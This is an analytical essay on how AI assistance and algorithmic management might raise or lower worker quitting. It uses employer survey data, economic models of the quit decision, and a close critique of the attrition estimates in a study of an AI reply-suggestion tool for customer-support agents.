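# AI Assistance, Algorithmic Management and Worker Turnover

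## What counts as AI assistance, algorithmic management and quitting

Worker turnover is the movement of people out of jobs, whether they resign, retire or lose the post. Pay, the work itself, the manager and the other jobs on offer all affect it, and software now affects several of these at once. A language model, which is a program that generates text, may suggest what a customer-support agent should type next, and this can make a hard job less stressful. In a warehouse, a program may assign each task, time it and report anyone who falls behind, which is a large part of a supervisor's job. Employers tend to buy both kinds of software to raise output per hour, but that doesn't show whether people will quit less or more, and there is no reason to expect the same effect on the agent and the warehouse worker.

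### Software that helps and software that manages

AI assistance is software that helps a worker do a task and whose suggestions the worker may ignore. Algorithmic management is software that does some or all of a manager's work. The OECD, a policy body of mostly rich countries, divides that work into instruction, monitoring and evaluation in *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* Instruction covers allocating schedules and activities, assigning clients to workers and telling people how to do a task. Monitoring means collecting information on how someone behaves or performs, including their hours, speed, location, fatigue and tone on phone calls. Evaluation covers targets, rewards, sanctions and leaderboards. Scheduling falls under instruction, but it also determines an hourly worker's weekly income, so it can matter more than its place in the list suggests.

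Algorithmic management doesn't have to involve AI. The OECD's definition includes software that only collects data on workers, such as an electronic time clock. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) defines it in nearly the same way, as using software to assign, supervise and evaluate work. Its main example is Uber, whose systems assign trips, adjust prices and score drivers.

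Uber is easy to classify, but a call centre is harder. Suppose a customer rings to complain about a double charge. Software transcribes the call as it happens, finds the refund policy and suggests a reply on the agent's screen, which the agent can read out, change or ignore. So far this is assistance. But the same program also uses the transcript to score the agent, based on how long the call took, how angry the customer sounded and whether the agent read out a compulsory notice. The supervisor sees that score next to the scores of everyone else on the shift.

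Some products on the market both assist agents and give supervisors information about their calls. RingCentral's *What is AI agent assist?*, a vendor's guide, describes a live transcript that brings up answers for the agent, and a running measure of the customer's mood that supervisors can also see. Another vendor, Call Center Studio, promises in *AI Agent Assist Real-Time Coaching* to score interactions and send "coaching moments" to supervisors while keeping agents in control of the conversation. CMSWire's *The Rise of AI as a Real-Time Coach*, from the trade press, lists both prompts for the agent during a call and alerts to the supervisor. These sources describe what the products can do, and a firm may use only one of the two functions. Vendors call the category "agent assist", while Christl (2023), in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, examined contact-centre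 software as automated management, and both names fit.

Since the name on the box settles so little, it is more useful to ask three things about any given tool.

One test of whether a tool is assistance is whether the worker may ignore it. In *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), support agents could ignore or edit every suggestion, so that part of the tool is clearly assistance. Konjen treats being able to deviate from a recommendation as a visible sign of autonomy at work. In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), most of the call-centre workers ignored the tags that an assistant attached to callers' emotions, because they could hear the emotion for themselves. One complained that the software "merely judges by volume level". An agent loses little by ignoring a wrong tag on her own screen, but ignoring it doesn't help her if it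 also goes on her record.

Who sees the data affects how a tool should be classified. A display of call length is a timer if only the agent sees it, monitoring if her supervisor sees it too, and a leaderboard if her colleagues do. Who sees the data can also change while the agent's screen stays the same, because a firm that keeps its transcripts can later decide to score them.

A bad score may lead to nothing, a friendly talk, a lost bonus or dismissal. "Coaching" can mean a helpful half-hour session or the first entry in a disciplinary file.

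The answers to these three questions sometimes conflict. Scheduling software may produce no score, but it still manages people because workers have to follow the rota. A dashboard that a supervisor looks at but never acts on is monitoring without discipline. If a study reports only that a firm "introduced AI", it leaves all three questions open, so readers cannot tell whether help or control caused even a well-measured change in quitting.

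### How common algorithmic management is

The broadest figures come from an OECD survey of employers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States, reported in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025). The polling company Ipsos did the fieldwork between June and August 2024. Mid-level managers at 6,047 firms answered for workplaces of 20 or more people, according to *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026). The survey covered 15 specific uses of software: four for instruction, seven for monitoring and four for evaluation. A firm counted as an adopter if it had at least one. The table gives the share of managers whose firms had each type of tool, with the four European countries combined in one column.

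| Type of tool | United States | Europe | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instruction | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluation | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Sanctioning poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

The top row, where America and Europe look alike, is the least informative. The OECD attributes the high overall rates to its broad definition. More than three-quarters of the American managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses. European firms typically had three to five, as Stan notes, and nearly a third of the Japanese adopters had exactly one. The types of use also differ. Among American firms, 72% track the speed of work, compared with 15% in Europe, and 55% track the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails, compared with 6%. Half of the American workplaces have a performance leaderboard that other staff can see,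 compared with 7% in Europe.

So in the United States, "a firm with algorithmic management" is likely to mean one where software monitors, ranks and penalises workers, while in Europe it is likely to mean one where software schedules shifts and records hours. A result on quitting from one may not apply to the other. The survey also counts firms that have a tool rather than workers who are subject to it, and it leaves out small workplaces. The respondents were managers, who reported a fair number of concerns about the tools but may not know everything that head office collects.

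*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that 42% of the EU employers in a survey already use AI for staffing decisions, although nearly half distrust it for that purpose. This is not a fall from the OECD's earlier figure of 79%, because it covers only AI and only staffing.

### Quits, dismissals and everything else

A quit is a departure the worker chooses, unlike a dismissal or layoff, which the employer chooses. Attrition, also called turnover, covers all departures from a job or firm, voluntary or not. Retention is the share of workers still in the job after a stated time. If a firm hires 100 people in January and 70 of them still work there a year later, twelve-month retention is 70% and attrition is 30%, regardless of who ended the other 30 jobs. Turnover intention is what workers say in surveys about planning to leave, and many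 who say they plan to leave stay for years because nothing better comes up.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions* divides departures into three groups. Quits are voluntary departures other than retirements and transfers to another location. Layoffs and discharges include firings for cause, the end of seasonal jobs and any layoff of more than seven days. Retirements, transfers, deaths and departures because of disability go into a residual group. The survey covers people on a payroll, so a self-employed courier who stops using the delivery app is not counted as having quit, and an agency worker in a warehouse is counted in the agency's figures. Some cases will always be doubtful. For example, a worker who resigns the day before a disciplinary hearing is recorded as having quit but may have left to avoid being fired.

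Many studies of workplace software have only the employer's monthly staff lists, so they count resignations and dismissals together, which can give a badly wrong picture of quitting. For example, a site of 100 people might lose two a month to resignation and two to dismissal. After the site adopts an AI assistant, weaker staff begin to hit their targets and dismissals fall to one a month. Attrition has fallen by a quarter, although employees are just as likely to quit as before. Data on monitoring software can mislead in the opposite direction. If a firm uses the software to identify and fire people who skip work, attrition rises while quits stay the same.

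The state of the economy also makes total departures harder to interpret, because the total may hardly change while the reasons for leaving change a great deal. In a slump, workers' outside option, meaning the best alternative they could take on leaving, gets worse, so they hold on to jobs they dislike just as employers are cutting posts. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, layoffs and discharges outnumbered quits in the United States from November 2008 to March 2010, peaking at 55.0% of all separations in April 2009. By April 2016 their share had fallen to 33.0%, while quits made up 58.4%.

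### From a monthly hazard to a yearly rate

Researchers usually measure quitting as a hazard: the chance, h, that a worker still in the job quits in the next period, most often a month. For the United States as a whole the monthly quit rate was 2.1% in October 2026, with layoffs and discharges at 1%, as Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*. To turn such a figure into a yearly one, start with the chance of staying. A worker with a hazard of 2.1% has a 97.9% chance of not quitting this month. The chance of getting through twelve months in a row is 0.979 multiplied by itself twelve times, or 0.775. The chance of having quit by the end of the year is whatever remains:

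1 − (1 − h)^12 = 1 − 0.979^12 ≈ 0.225, or about 22.5%.

Adding up twelve months of 2.1% would give 25.2%, which is too high because a person who quits in March cannot quit the same job again in June. The error is small when the hazard is low, but at 10% a month the sum is an impossible 120%, while the formula gives 72%. (Firms do sometimes report annual turnover above 100%, because they divide the year's departures by the average headcount and several people can leave the same post in a year.) The formula also works for all departures if h includes dismissals. When h covers only quits, the result is the chance that a worker will quit within the year if the employer does not remove them first.

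It also assumes that h is the same for every worker in every month, but new hires leave at much higher rates than anyone else. Neither the employer nor the worker knows at the start how well the job will suit the worker. Workers it suits badly find out within weeks or months and leave, so those still there after a year are disproportionately the ones it suited. This change in who remains, called selection, would lower the hazard over time even if no one came to like the work more. People who stay also gain things they would lose by leaving, such as seniority, a better shift, friends and knowledge of the firm's own systems.

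Suppose 90 of a firm's 100 workers are settled, with a hazard of 1% a month, and ten are recent hires with a hazard of 12%. The average is 2.1%, the same as the national figure. If those hazards hold for a year, about 18 of the original 100 will quit, fewer than the 22 or 23 that the formula gives when applied to the average. Much of the quitting happens in the same few jobs, as one new hire replaces another.

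Suppose the firm gives an AI tool to a team in which half the people are recent hires, perhaps because beginners need the most help, and the tool has no effect on quitting. That team's hazard is 6.5% a month, compared with 2.1% for a team without the tool and with the firm's usual share of recent hires. Comparing the two teams would make it look as if the tool triples quitting.

Following the same workers before and after they receive the tool does not solve this problem, because they have all been in the job longer by the second measurement and would be quitting less anyway. Staggered rollouts, in which workers receive the tool at different dates and those still waiting serve as the comparison group, can introduce another bias. A worker who gets the tool in her sixth month has already stayed for five. Crediting those months to the tool makes it appear to reduce quitting even if it has no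 effect. The comparison has to be between workers who have been in the job equally long at the same date, some with the tool and some still without it.

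## Why AI could lower or raise quitting: the theory

The same software can improve one part of a job and worsen another, so a list of its good and bad points won't show whether quitting will rise or fall. A simple model helps by putting all the effects on one scale.

### A model of the decision to quit

Let V_stay be the value a worker places on staying, including her pay, how much she likes the work and what she expects from the job in later months. Let V_out be the value of her outside option. Chance events, such as a row with her supervisor or a call from a recruiter, also affect her decision each month, so workers in the same position can make different choices. A worker quits when V_stay, plus the effect of that month's chance events, falls below V_out.

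Economists often assume that luck follows what they call an extreme value distribution, because the monthly quit hazard, q, then takes a simple form known as the logit:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(V_stay − V_out))

Hoffman and Burks (2020), in *Worker overconfidence*, built a model of this kind for truck drivers, who decided each week whether to stay or quit. A driver who stayed got the week's earnings, the enjoyment or unpleasantness of the job, and the chance to decide again the next week. If he quit, he got his outside option, minus a penalty if he still owed the firm for his training.

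The values have no natural unit such as dollars. Their scale comes from the luck, which has a standard deviation of about 1.8. With a gap of 3 between V_stay and V_out, only an unusually bad month makes someone leave. The numbers in the table are illustrative, not estimates from any workplace. A call-centre agent starts with a gap of 3. Her employer introduces an assistant that makes calls less stressful, which raises her V_stay by 0.5. In the last row, the same assistant also controls how she works, and her dislike of this lowers V_stay by 0.8.

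| Situation | Gap | Quits per month | Quits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 3.0 | 4.7% | 44% |
| Assistant relieves stress | 3.5 | 2.9% | 30% |
| Assistant relieves stress and controls the agent | 2.7 | 6.3% | 54% |

The assistant relieves as much stress in the last row as in the row above. An agent could truthfully say in a survey that the assistant makes her calls easier and still be more likely to quit because of it.

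Adding 0.5 to the gap divides the odds of quitting by about 1.65 whatever the starting gap, but the fall in percentage points depends on the starting gap. For a new hire with a gap of 2, the monthly hazard falls from 11.9% to 7.6%. For a settled worker with a gap of 4, the same benefit lowers it from 1.8% to 1.1%. So a larger percentage-point fall in quitting among new hires doesn't by itself show that the tool helped them more.

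Because V_stay includes what workers expect from the job in the future, quitting may change before the software arrives. If a team hears in winter that call scoring will start in spring, some agents may quit in winter. Researchers who use that team as the comparison group in a staggered rollout will then underestimate how much scoring raises quitting. Other agents may wait a few months to see whether the firm drops the scoring, even if they dislike it, because they may not be able to get the same job back if they quit.

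### Pay can make up for a worse job

In the last row of the table, the assistant leaves the agent worse off by 0.3. A pay rise worth 0.3 to her would bring her hazard back to 4.7%. Economists call such extra pay a compensating differential, an idea that goes back to Adam Smith. In *The theory of equalizing differences*, Rosen (1987) described these differentials as the pay gaps that offset jobs' other advantages and drawbacks, making the jobs equally attractive overall.

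People differ in how much they mind a particular drawback of a job. In Rosen's *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets*, workers sort themselves into jobs partly by taste. An employer who starts monitoring staff should therefore lose the people who hate it most and replace them with people who mind it less or who want the money. After a few years, the firm's quit rate may be no higher than its neighbours', even if most people would dislike working there. That rate would then be a poor guide to how many people quit when an employer introduces monitoring software to workers who didn't choose a monitored job.

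Comparing different jobs can mislead in the other direction. Healthcare Economist's *Do more capable workers get better working conditions?* (2012) points out that more capable workers typically have the best conditions, although the theory might suggest that good conditions go with low pay. One reason is that people who can earn more give up some of that pay for more pleasant work. Closely monitored jobs may therefore have low pay and high turnover even if monitoring caused neither.

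Employers have to compensate workers for a worse job only if those workers can leave. Where other jobs are scarce, a firm can introduce unpopular software without raising pay and still lose few people.

### Why people might stay longer

The psychologists Arnold Bakker and Evangelia Demerouti divide the features of a job into demands and resources. Demands, such as time pressure and angry customers, take sustained effort and can exhaust people. Resources, such as autonomy, useful feedback and a supportive supervisor, help people do the work and keep them motivated. Resources also reduce the strain that demands cause, so a bad shift does less harm to someone with a good supervisor. Exhaustion and low motivation both make people more likely to leave.

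AI assistance can directly reduce the demands of a job. An agent with a furious customer on the line has to find the refund policy while keeping her voice calm. Keeping calm is emotional labour, which means managing one's feelings as part of the job. If software finds the policy and drafts a polite reply, she has more attention left for the customer. The customer also has less reason to shout if she answers quickly and correctly. Even an agent who ignores the assistant may benefit if it helps her colleagues solve more problems the first time, so that fewer customers ring back angry.

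New hires might gain most from an AI assistant, because they are still finding out whether the job suits them. Jovanovic's *Job Matching and the Theory of Turnover* (1979) is the classic model of that process. If an assistant brings beginners up to standard in one month instead of six, fewer of them will spend their first weeks failing in front of customers and conclude that the job is not for them. But the assistant also narrows the difference in performance between a good match and a bad one, so new hires learn less from their performance about whether the job suits them. Some of those who stay might have been happier elsewhere.

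When pay depends on output, a tool that raises output also raises pay, as long as the employer doesn't change the bonus scheme. A worker on a flat hourly wage earns no more, though she may worry less about dismissal if the tool helps her meet her targets.

Software may also make management fairer. It can assign bad shifts by a fixed rule, whereas a supervisor might spare his friends. *Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) argues that monitoring data can give workers feedback that doesn't rely on a supervisor's judgement, which may be arbitrary. How much this helps depends on the supervisor. Workers he undervalued gain and his favourites lose, while a good supervisor's team may gain nothing.

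### Why people might leave sooner

People can resent control even when it requires little of them. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) had one participant, the agent, choose how much to do for another, the principal, who could first impose a minimum. Most agents did less when the principal imposed one, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. The principal's earnings did not steadily rise or fall as the minimum increased. A low minimum can reduce goodwill while forcing people to do very little, whereas a high one may force them to do enough to make up for the loss. The experiment is evidence that people dislike control, but it can't show how many would quit over it, because the agents couldn't leave for a better principal.

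Loss of autonomy and dislike of being watched often occur together, but they have different remedies. A warehouse worker whose scanner dictates every item she picks has lost autonomy even if nobody looks at her times, and letting her override the instructions would help. A programmer whose employer logs his keystrokes may still choose how to work, so that remedy would do nothing for him, but he would benefit from limits on who sees the log.

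Belloc and colleagues include this dislike in a model of digital monitoring. An employer dismisses a worker after a bad result if it notices that the worker was to blame. Under their assumptions, for a given wage the worker chooses

effort = p × m × (w − w0) / c

Here p is how much effort improves the chance of a good result, m is the chance that the employer notices, w is the wage, w0 is what the worker could get after dismissal, and c is how quickly effort becomes unpleasant. Monitoring software raises m, and it raises c because people dislike it. It may also raise p by helping to organise the work better. If it doubles m and c and leaves p unchanged, effort and output stay the same. But the same effort is now twice as unpleasant, and a bad result is twice as likely to get the worker dismissed. Workers therefore have more reason to quit, which a manager who looked only at output would miss.

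In the full model, the employer also resets the wage, and wages and effort can each rise or fall overall. Belloc and colleagues expect a works council or union to weaken all three of the software's effects, because it limits how the employer can use the data and gives workers a say.

An older theory gives a reason to expect lower pay. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, started from the fact that employers can't watch everyone all the time. A firm therefore pays extra, so that a worker caught shirking loses a job worth keeping. With slightly different letters from theirs, the lowest wage at which nobody shirks is

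w = u + e + e × (a + b + r) / d

where u is unemployment benefit, e is what effort costs the worker, a is the rate at which unemployed people find jobs, b is the rate at which jobs end for outside reasons such as relocation, r is the worker's discount rate and d is the rate at which the employer catches shirkers. Take a benefit worth $8 an hour, an effort cost of $4, and a, b and r adding up to 0.3 a month. With a detection rate of 0.2 a month, the firm has to pay $18 an hour. If software triples the rate to 0.6, $14 is enough.

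A worker in this example needs $12 to cover the effort and the lost benefit. Better monitoring cuts her pay above that amount from $6 to $2, so she has less to lose by leaving. This link to quitting goes beyond the basic model of Shapiro and Stiglitz, in which people never choose to quit. It also depends on other firms, since workers can leave for better pay if only their own firm monitors more and pays less, but not if every firm does.

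In practice the link between pay and monitoring may be weak. *Carrots and Sticks* (Leonard, 1987) examined 200 firms in one sector of one American state and found little evidence that higher wages went with less supervision or lower turnover. Firms also rarely cut wages outright, so if monitoring lowers pay at all, it may do so through years of smaller raises.

A faster pace is a more immediate risk. An agent who takes 40 ten-minute calls in an eight-hour shift has a two-minute pause after each. If an AI assistant shortens the calls to eight minutes and she still takes 40, her pauses double to four minutes. If the employer fills the pauses with more calls, she takes 60 and talks for the full eight hours. The assistant saves two minutes per call in both cases, so measuring that saving would not show whether the job had become easier.

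The ratchet effect, in which an employer raises targets once workers show they can produce more, takes longer to appear. Say the agent earns a bonus for every call above 40, and the assistant lets her take 50. At first she earns more. A year later the employer sets the threshold at 50, and she works harder than she used to for no bonus. Strong performers have the largest bonuses to lose. *Analyzing the Aftermath of a Compensation Reduction* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2018) studied a sales firm that cut commissions by 18%, which lowered median take-home pay by 7%. It found that turnover rose among the most productive workers.

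The chance of such departures may restrain employers. Bojilov (2013), in *Incentives to Work or Incentives to Quit?*, cites a theoretical result that outside options discourage firms from changing piece rates after they learn how able their workers are. The ratchet is therefore a bigger danger where workers have few outside options, and it may make those workers miserable without causing many of them to quit.

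AI can also change the mix of work by taking over whole tasks. If 30 of the agent's 40 calls are easy and a chatbot takes 20 of those, half of what remains is hard. If the employer then fills her shift back up to 40 calls with the same mix, she handles 20 hard ones a day instead of 10. Some skilled agents may find this more interesting, but new hires lose easy calls they would have learned the job on.

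Fear of replacement reduces the value of staying in a job by making its future less certain. Suppose a job is worth $100 a month more to a worker than her best alternative, and she discounts the future by 1% a month. If she expects to keep the job indefinitely, that advantage is worth $10,000 to her today. If she thinks there is a 2% chance each month that AI will replace her, it is worth about $3,400, so she could be willing to leave for a much smaller offer. She also has less reason to work hard. Shapiro and Stiglitz note that the threat of dismissal matters less to someone who expects to leave anyway. But if AI threatens the same job at every firm, her alternatives get worse too, and she may stay where she is.

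Finally, a manager does things that software may not replace. She might swap a shift for someone whose child is ill, or notice that a usually cheerful worker has gone quiet. Software that handles the rota can give her more time for this, but it can also lead the employer to decide that one manager is enough for three teams. On Bakker and Demerouti's account, losing a supportive manager should most harm people whose work is already demanding, because they relied most on the support.

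### Effects that could go either way

Suppose an agent learns from the assistant's suggestions how to fix a technical fault, and after a few months can do it alone. Other firms will pay for that skill, so her outside options improve and she is more likely to leave. If she only learns the quirks of her employer's own system, she becomes more valuable only to that employer. Employers know that workers may leave once trained. *Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training*, by Hoffman and Burks, studies a trucking firm that made drivers pay a penalty if they left too soon after training. Two such contracts significantly reduced quitting. An AI assistant may provide general training without such a contract.

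It may also have the opposite effect, because an agent who reads out answers for two years without learning them could struggle in a job that has no assistant. Her outside option would then be worse. In the model, a fall of 0.5 in V_out reduces quitting exactly as much as stress relief worth 0.5, with either one taking the monthly rate from 4.7% to 2.9%. So lower quitting alone does not show that a job has improved.

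An AI assistant's effect on quitting also depends on whether other employers offer it. If only one call centre has a good assistant, its agents have a reason to stay. If every call centre buys the same product, agents can quit without giving it up, so the first firm loses its advantage in retention even though the tool still makes the work easier.

More accurate feedback could also either raise or lower quitting. The truck drivers in Hoffman and Burks's *Worker overconfidence* at first overestimated their weekly mileage by roughly 500 miles, about a quarter of average productivity. Among drivers with the same record, those who expected to drive 100 miles more were about 6% less likely to quit. This is a correlation, but it suggests that optimism keeps some people in the job. A dashboard that showed drivers their likely mileage might lead the optimists to quit and reassure those who had underestimated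 themselves. When the researchers told some drivers at another firm that truckers tend to be overconfident, the drivers' expectations fell somewhat, but the effect seemed to fade, and the evidence was too limited to show whether it changed quitting.

Better measurement also speeds up the learning Jovanovic described. In a common version of his model, after n weeks a worker gives a weight of n / (n + k) to her own results and the rest to her original expectations. k is larger when weekly results are noisier. If k is 10, her results count for half after ten weeks. If software reduces the noise enough to lower k to 5, they count for half after five weeks. People in the wrong job then leave sooner, so quitting rises in the first weeks and falls later, and the total over a year may barely change.

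Who leaves matters as much as how many leave. Bojilov studied sorting, in which weak performers leave and strong ones stay, at a call centre in South Carolina. He used a model in which each worker compares the job with a new outside offer every period. Tying pay more closely to output makes the job worth more to strong performers relative to weak ones. He estimated that most of the extra profit from replacing hourly pay with the best available scheme would come from the change in who stayed, and less from people working harder.

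Software that scores calls could have a similar effect if pay depends on the scores. If five agents resolve 20 calls a day, five resolve 30, and two of the weaker agents quit, the average rises 5%, from 25 to 26.25, even though no one has improved. An assistant that mainly helps weak performers could do the reverse. It might keep them in the job and drive out some of the strongest, whose skill no longer earns them much of a bonus or any special standing, and the overall quit rate could stay the same.

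### The pattern each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms differ in whom they affect and when. The table shows what researchers should see if each acted alone. The last column covers how binding the tool is, meaning how far workers must obey it or bear the consequences of its scores.

| Mechanism | Effect on quits | By tenure | By skill | Time since adoption | How binding the tool is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
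| Less stress, kinder customers | Fall | Similar for all | Similar for all | Soon; lasts unless workload rises | Optional tool is enough |
| Faster competence | Fall | Mostly new hires | Weakest gain most | Soon, then again with each new intake | Optional tool is enough |
| Higher bonuses | Fall | Those whose output rises most | Those whose output rises most | From the first payout; ends if targets rise | Optional tool is enough |
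| More even-handed decisions | Fall | Old favourites may lose | Undervalued workers gain | After a few rotas or reviews | Must bind supervisors |
| Loss of autonomy | Rise | Mostly experienced workers | Skilled lose most | Soon; fades as objectors leave | Stronger the more it binds |
| Dislike of being watched | Rise | Mostly those hired before adoption | No clear pattern | Soon; fades as objectors leave | Depends on who sees the data |
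| Faster pace | Rise | Mostly new hires | Slower workers suffer most | Once the employer refills saved time | Stronger with enforced quotas |
| Ratchet effect | Rise | Those who have seen targets rise | Strong performers lose most | Late, after targets change | Targets bind even if the tool does not |
| Harder remaining tasks | Rise | Mostly new hires | Weakest suffer most | Grows as AI takes more tasks | Makes little difference |
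| Fear of replacement | Rise, unless other jobs are at risk too | Those with most years ahead | Those whose tasks AI does well | Possibly before adoption | Makes little difference |
| Loss of a manager's support | Rise | Mostly new hires | Struggling workers suffer most | When the firm cuts supervisors | Stronger if nobody can hear an appeal |
| Skills from the tool | Rise if portable, fall if workers depend on it | After months of use | Those who learn most | Late | Optional tool is enough |
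| Sorting | Rise among weak performers, fall among strong ones | Mostly new hires | Opposite for weak and strong | Early rise, then a fall | Scores must affect pay or discipline |

Several explanations for a change in quitting would look alike in a firm's records, especially in quit rates by tenure. *Wages, Separations, and Job Tenure* (Mortensen, 1988) compared two explanations of why pay and turnover change with time in a job: workers gain skills useful to their own firm, and bad matches end early. It found that workers would leave in qualitatively the same pattern under both. Similarly, quitting among new hires could fall because an AI assistant taught them the job, raised their bonuses or made the work less stressful.

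Researchers may learn more from how binding the tool is. If a worker can ignore a suggestion and nobody records whether she does, the suggestion itself can hardly make her worse off, except by distracting her. If workers still quit more after getting such a tool, the likely causes are accompanying changes, such as higher quotas or fear of replacement. A firm could test the effect of being watched by giving two similar teams the same assistant and targets, but letting supervisors see only one team's scores.

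## AI suggestions in customer support: evidence from staggered rollouts

In the best-known study of AI assistance and staff turnover, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company, some of whom received an AI tool that suggested replies. Agents with the tool resolved about 15% more problems an hour and were less likely to leave. The evidence on output is much stronger than the evidence on leaving, because researchers can compare the same agent's output before and after she gets the tool, whereas to study leaving they have to compare different agents.

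### The tool and its rollout

The agents used text chat to answer technical questions from small American businesses about topics such as payroll, taxes and lost passwords. About 89% of the agents were outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines, and many worked for outsourcing firms. A chat took about 40 minutes on average, and much of that time went to diagnosing the problem. Agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for hitting targets, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical agent's take-home pay.

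The tool used an early version of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. Its supplier trained it on past chats, along with data on how long each took and whether the agent solved the problem. The supplier also marked the chats of the company's top performers so that the tool would learn their habits. During a chat, the tool suggested replies and links to technical documents, and only the agent could see these suggestions.

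The agents could ignore these suggestions, but the company already monitored their work closely. It tracked how long all agents' chats took, how many problems they solved and what customers said in surveys, and managers gave them weekly feedback. Because this monitoring was in place before the AI suggestions, the study can't show what happens when an employer introduces both together.

After a small randomised pilot in August 2020, most agents who got the tool received it between that autumn and early 2021, about two years before ChatGPT. Each agent needed a three-hour training session, and the supplier had only two people to run them. The company had also bought a limited number of licences, and when an agent with a licence left, a new agent took over that licence. Managers at each office decided who went to which session, and tried to send teammates at different times so that customers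 wouldn't face long waits. The share of agents with the tool on an average team rose from about 5% in October 2020 to about 70% by January 2021.

### What changed in the work

To estimate the effect on output, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a difference-in-differences regression. This compares the change in an agent's output after she gets the tool with the change over the same months among agents without it:

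output = month effect + agent effect + tenure effect + β × AI + error

The variable AI is 1 in months when the agent has the tool and 0 in other months, so β is the tool's effect. The month effect accounts for things that affect everyone, such as tax season. The agent effect accounts for lasting differences between agents, which were large. Agents who later got the tool resolved 2.0 problems an hour before they had it, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. The estimate of β was 0.30 extra problems an hour, or 15% of the pre-tool rate of 2.0.

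Chats became nearly four minutes shorter. New and less skilled agents gained the most. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't have it. The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their work fell slightly on some measures.

Customers also became more pleasant. The researchers used another language model to score the tone of customers' messages from −1 to 1. The average had been 0.14, and the tool raised it by 0.18, or half a standard deviation. Customers had asked to speak to a manager in 3.8% of chats, and this share fell by nearly a quarter. Agents regularly faced swearing and abuse, so kinder treatment could plausibly lead some to stay. However, there is no direct evidence that they felt less stressed. The tone of their own messages hardly changed, but those messages were already almost always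 cheerful, as the job required.

Some agents also learned from the tool. When it broke down, agents who had used it for only a month were hardly faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for three months were still faster. This lasting gain appeared among agents who had followed many of the tool's suggestions from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. The estimates are noisy because breakdowns were rare. Agents' written English also improved, especially in the Philippines. Other call centres would pay for better English and a better way of diagnosing faults, so the tool may have improved agents' job prospects elsewhere while making their current job easier.

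### How the researchers measured departures

For each month an agent was in the data, the researchers recorded a 1 if she left that month and a 0 if she stayed. They then estimated

left = month effect + tenure effect + location and employer effects + β × AI + error

Here β is the difference in the chance of leaving in a given month between agents with the same tenure who did and did not have the tool, after adjusting for location and employer.

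This regression has no agent effect, which would compare each person with herself. An agent can leave only once, so the regression has to compare different people. If the agents who got the tool were more reliable to begin with, the estimated effect of the tool may reflect that difference.

Agents also had to stay long enough to receive the tool, which causes the bias described earlier for staggered rollouts. To deal with it, Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped the months before each agent got the tool and compared agents who had it with agents who never did.

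In the 2023 version of the paper, the tool reduced an agent's chance of leaving in a given month by an average of 8.7 percentage points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 15 points. Among agents who had been in the job for less than six months when the tool arrived, the chance fell by about 10 points from a base of about 25%. Attrition fell at every skill level, and the size of the drop showed no clear trend across levels.

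The 25% is a monthly rate, so the effect is larger than it may first appear. If 25% of new agents leave each month, 18% remain after six months, compared with 38% if 15% leave each month.

The attrition rate also includes dismissals, because the company's records didn't separate them from resignations. Some or all of the fall could therefore come from fewer dismissals, particularly among agents in their first two months, whom the company regarded as still in training.

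### Why the true effect may be smaller

Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned that their estimate would be too large if the company tended to give the tool to agents it expected to stay. Managers had good reason to do this, because training places were scarce and would be wasted on agents who had just resigned. The agents who got the tool were also better at the job beforehand, so they were probably less likely to be dismissed.

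Dropping the months before treatment may have exaggerated the effect even if managers chose agents at random. Suppose that 100 of 200 agents with equal tenure have the tool in November, and that it has no effect on leaving. Ten agents in each group leave that month. In December, 45 of the 90 remaining agents without the tool receive it, and the researchers' method drops those 45 agents' earlier months from the data. November's comparison group shrinks from 100 agents to 55 but still includes all ten leavers. Its attrition rate is now 18%, compared with 10% among agents with the tool, so the tool wrongly appears to reduce monthly attrition by eight points.

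If the true monthly rate is 15% and the rest of the example is unchanged, the comparison group's measured rate is 26%. That 11-point gap is very close to the reported fall of 10 points from 25%, so the error could be as large as the reported effect. This doesn't prove that the tool had no effect, because the size of the error depends on how many agents were waiting for the tool, and by early 2021 most of those who would get it already had it. A better method would keep the waiting months and count each agent as untreated until the day she got the tool. With the example's original rate of 10%, this method gives the correct rate for both groups.

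The 25% monthly base also looks too high, since it would mean that 97% of new agents left within a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year, or about 7% a month. New agents leave faster than others, but the average for the whole attrition sample was even higher, at 28.8% a month.

One possible reason is that almost every agent seems to have counted as leaving once, presumably in their last month in the data. A rate of 28.8% over the sample's 17,902 monthly records comes to about 5,156 departures, and the comparison included about 5,150 agents. Some of these agents were surely still at work when the data ended in June 2021. Others may have moved to another client of the same outsourcing firm, which would remove them from this company's chats without ending their employment.

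If the researchers counted departures this way, they would distort the base more than the difference between the groups, because everyone in the final month would count as leaving, with or without the tool, and the month effect would absorb much of this. Still, the 25% and 15% figures are not a reliable basis for estimating how many new hires an assistant would save.

The pattern across agents is weak evidence about the cause. The large fall in attrition among new agents fits the theory that the tool helped beginners become competent sooner. But in the logit model, an equal benefit to every agent would produce the same pattern, because a benefit that cut a monthly rate from 25% to 15% would cut a rate of 8% only to 4.4%. The error from dropping waiting months also grows with the attrition rate, so it would produce the largest apparent fall among new agents.

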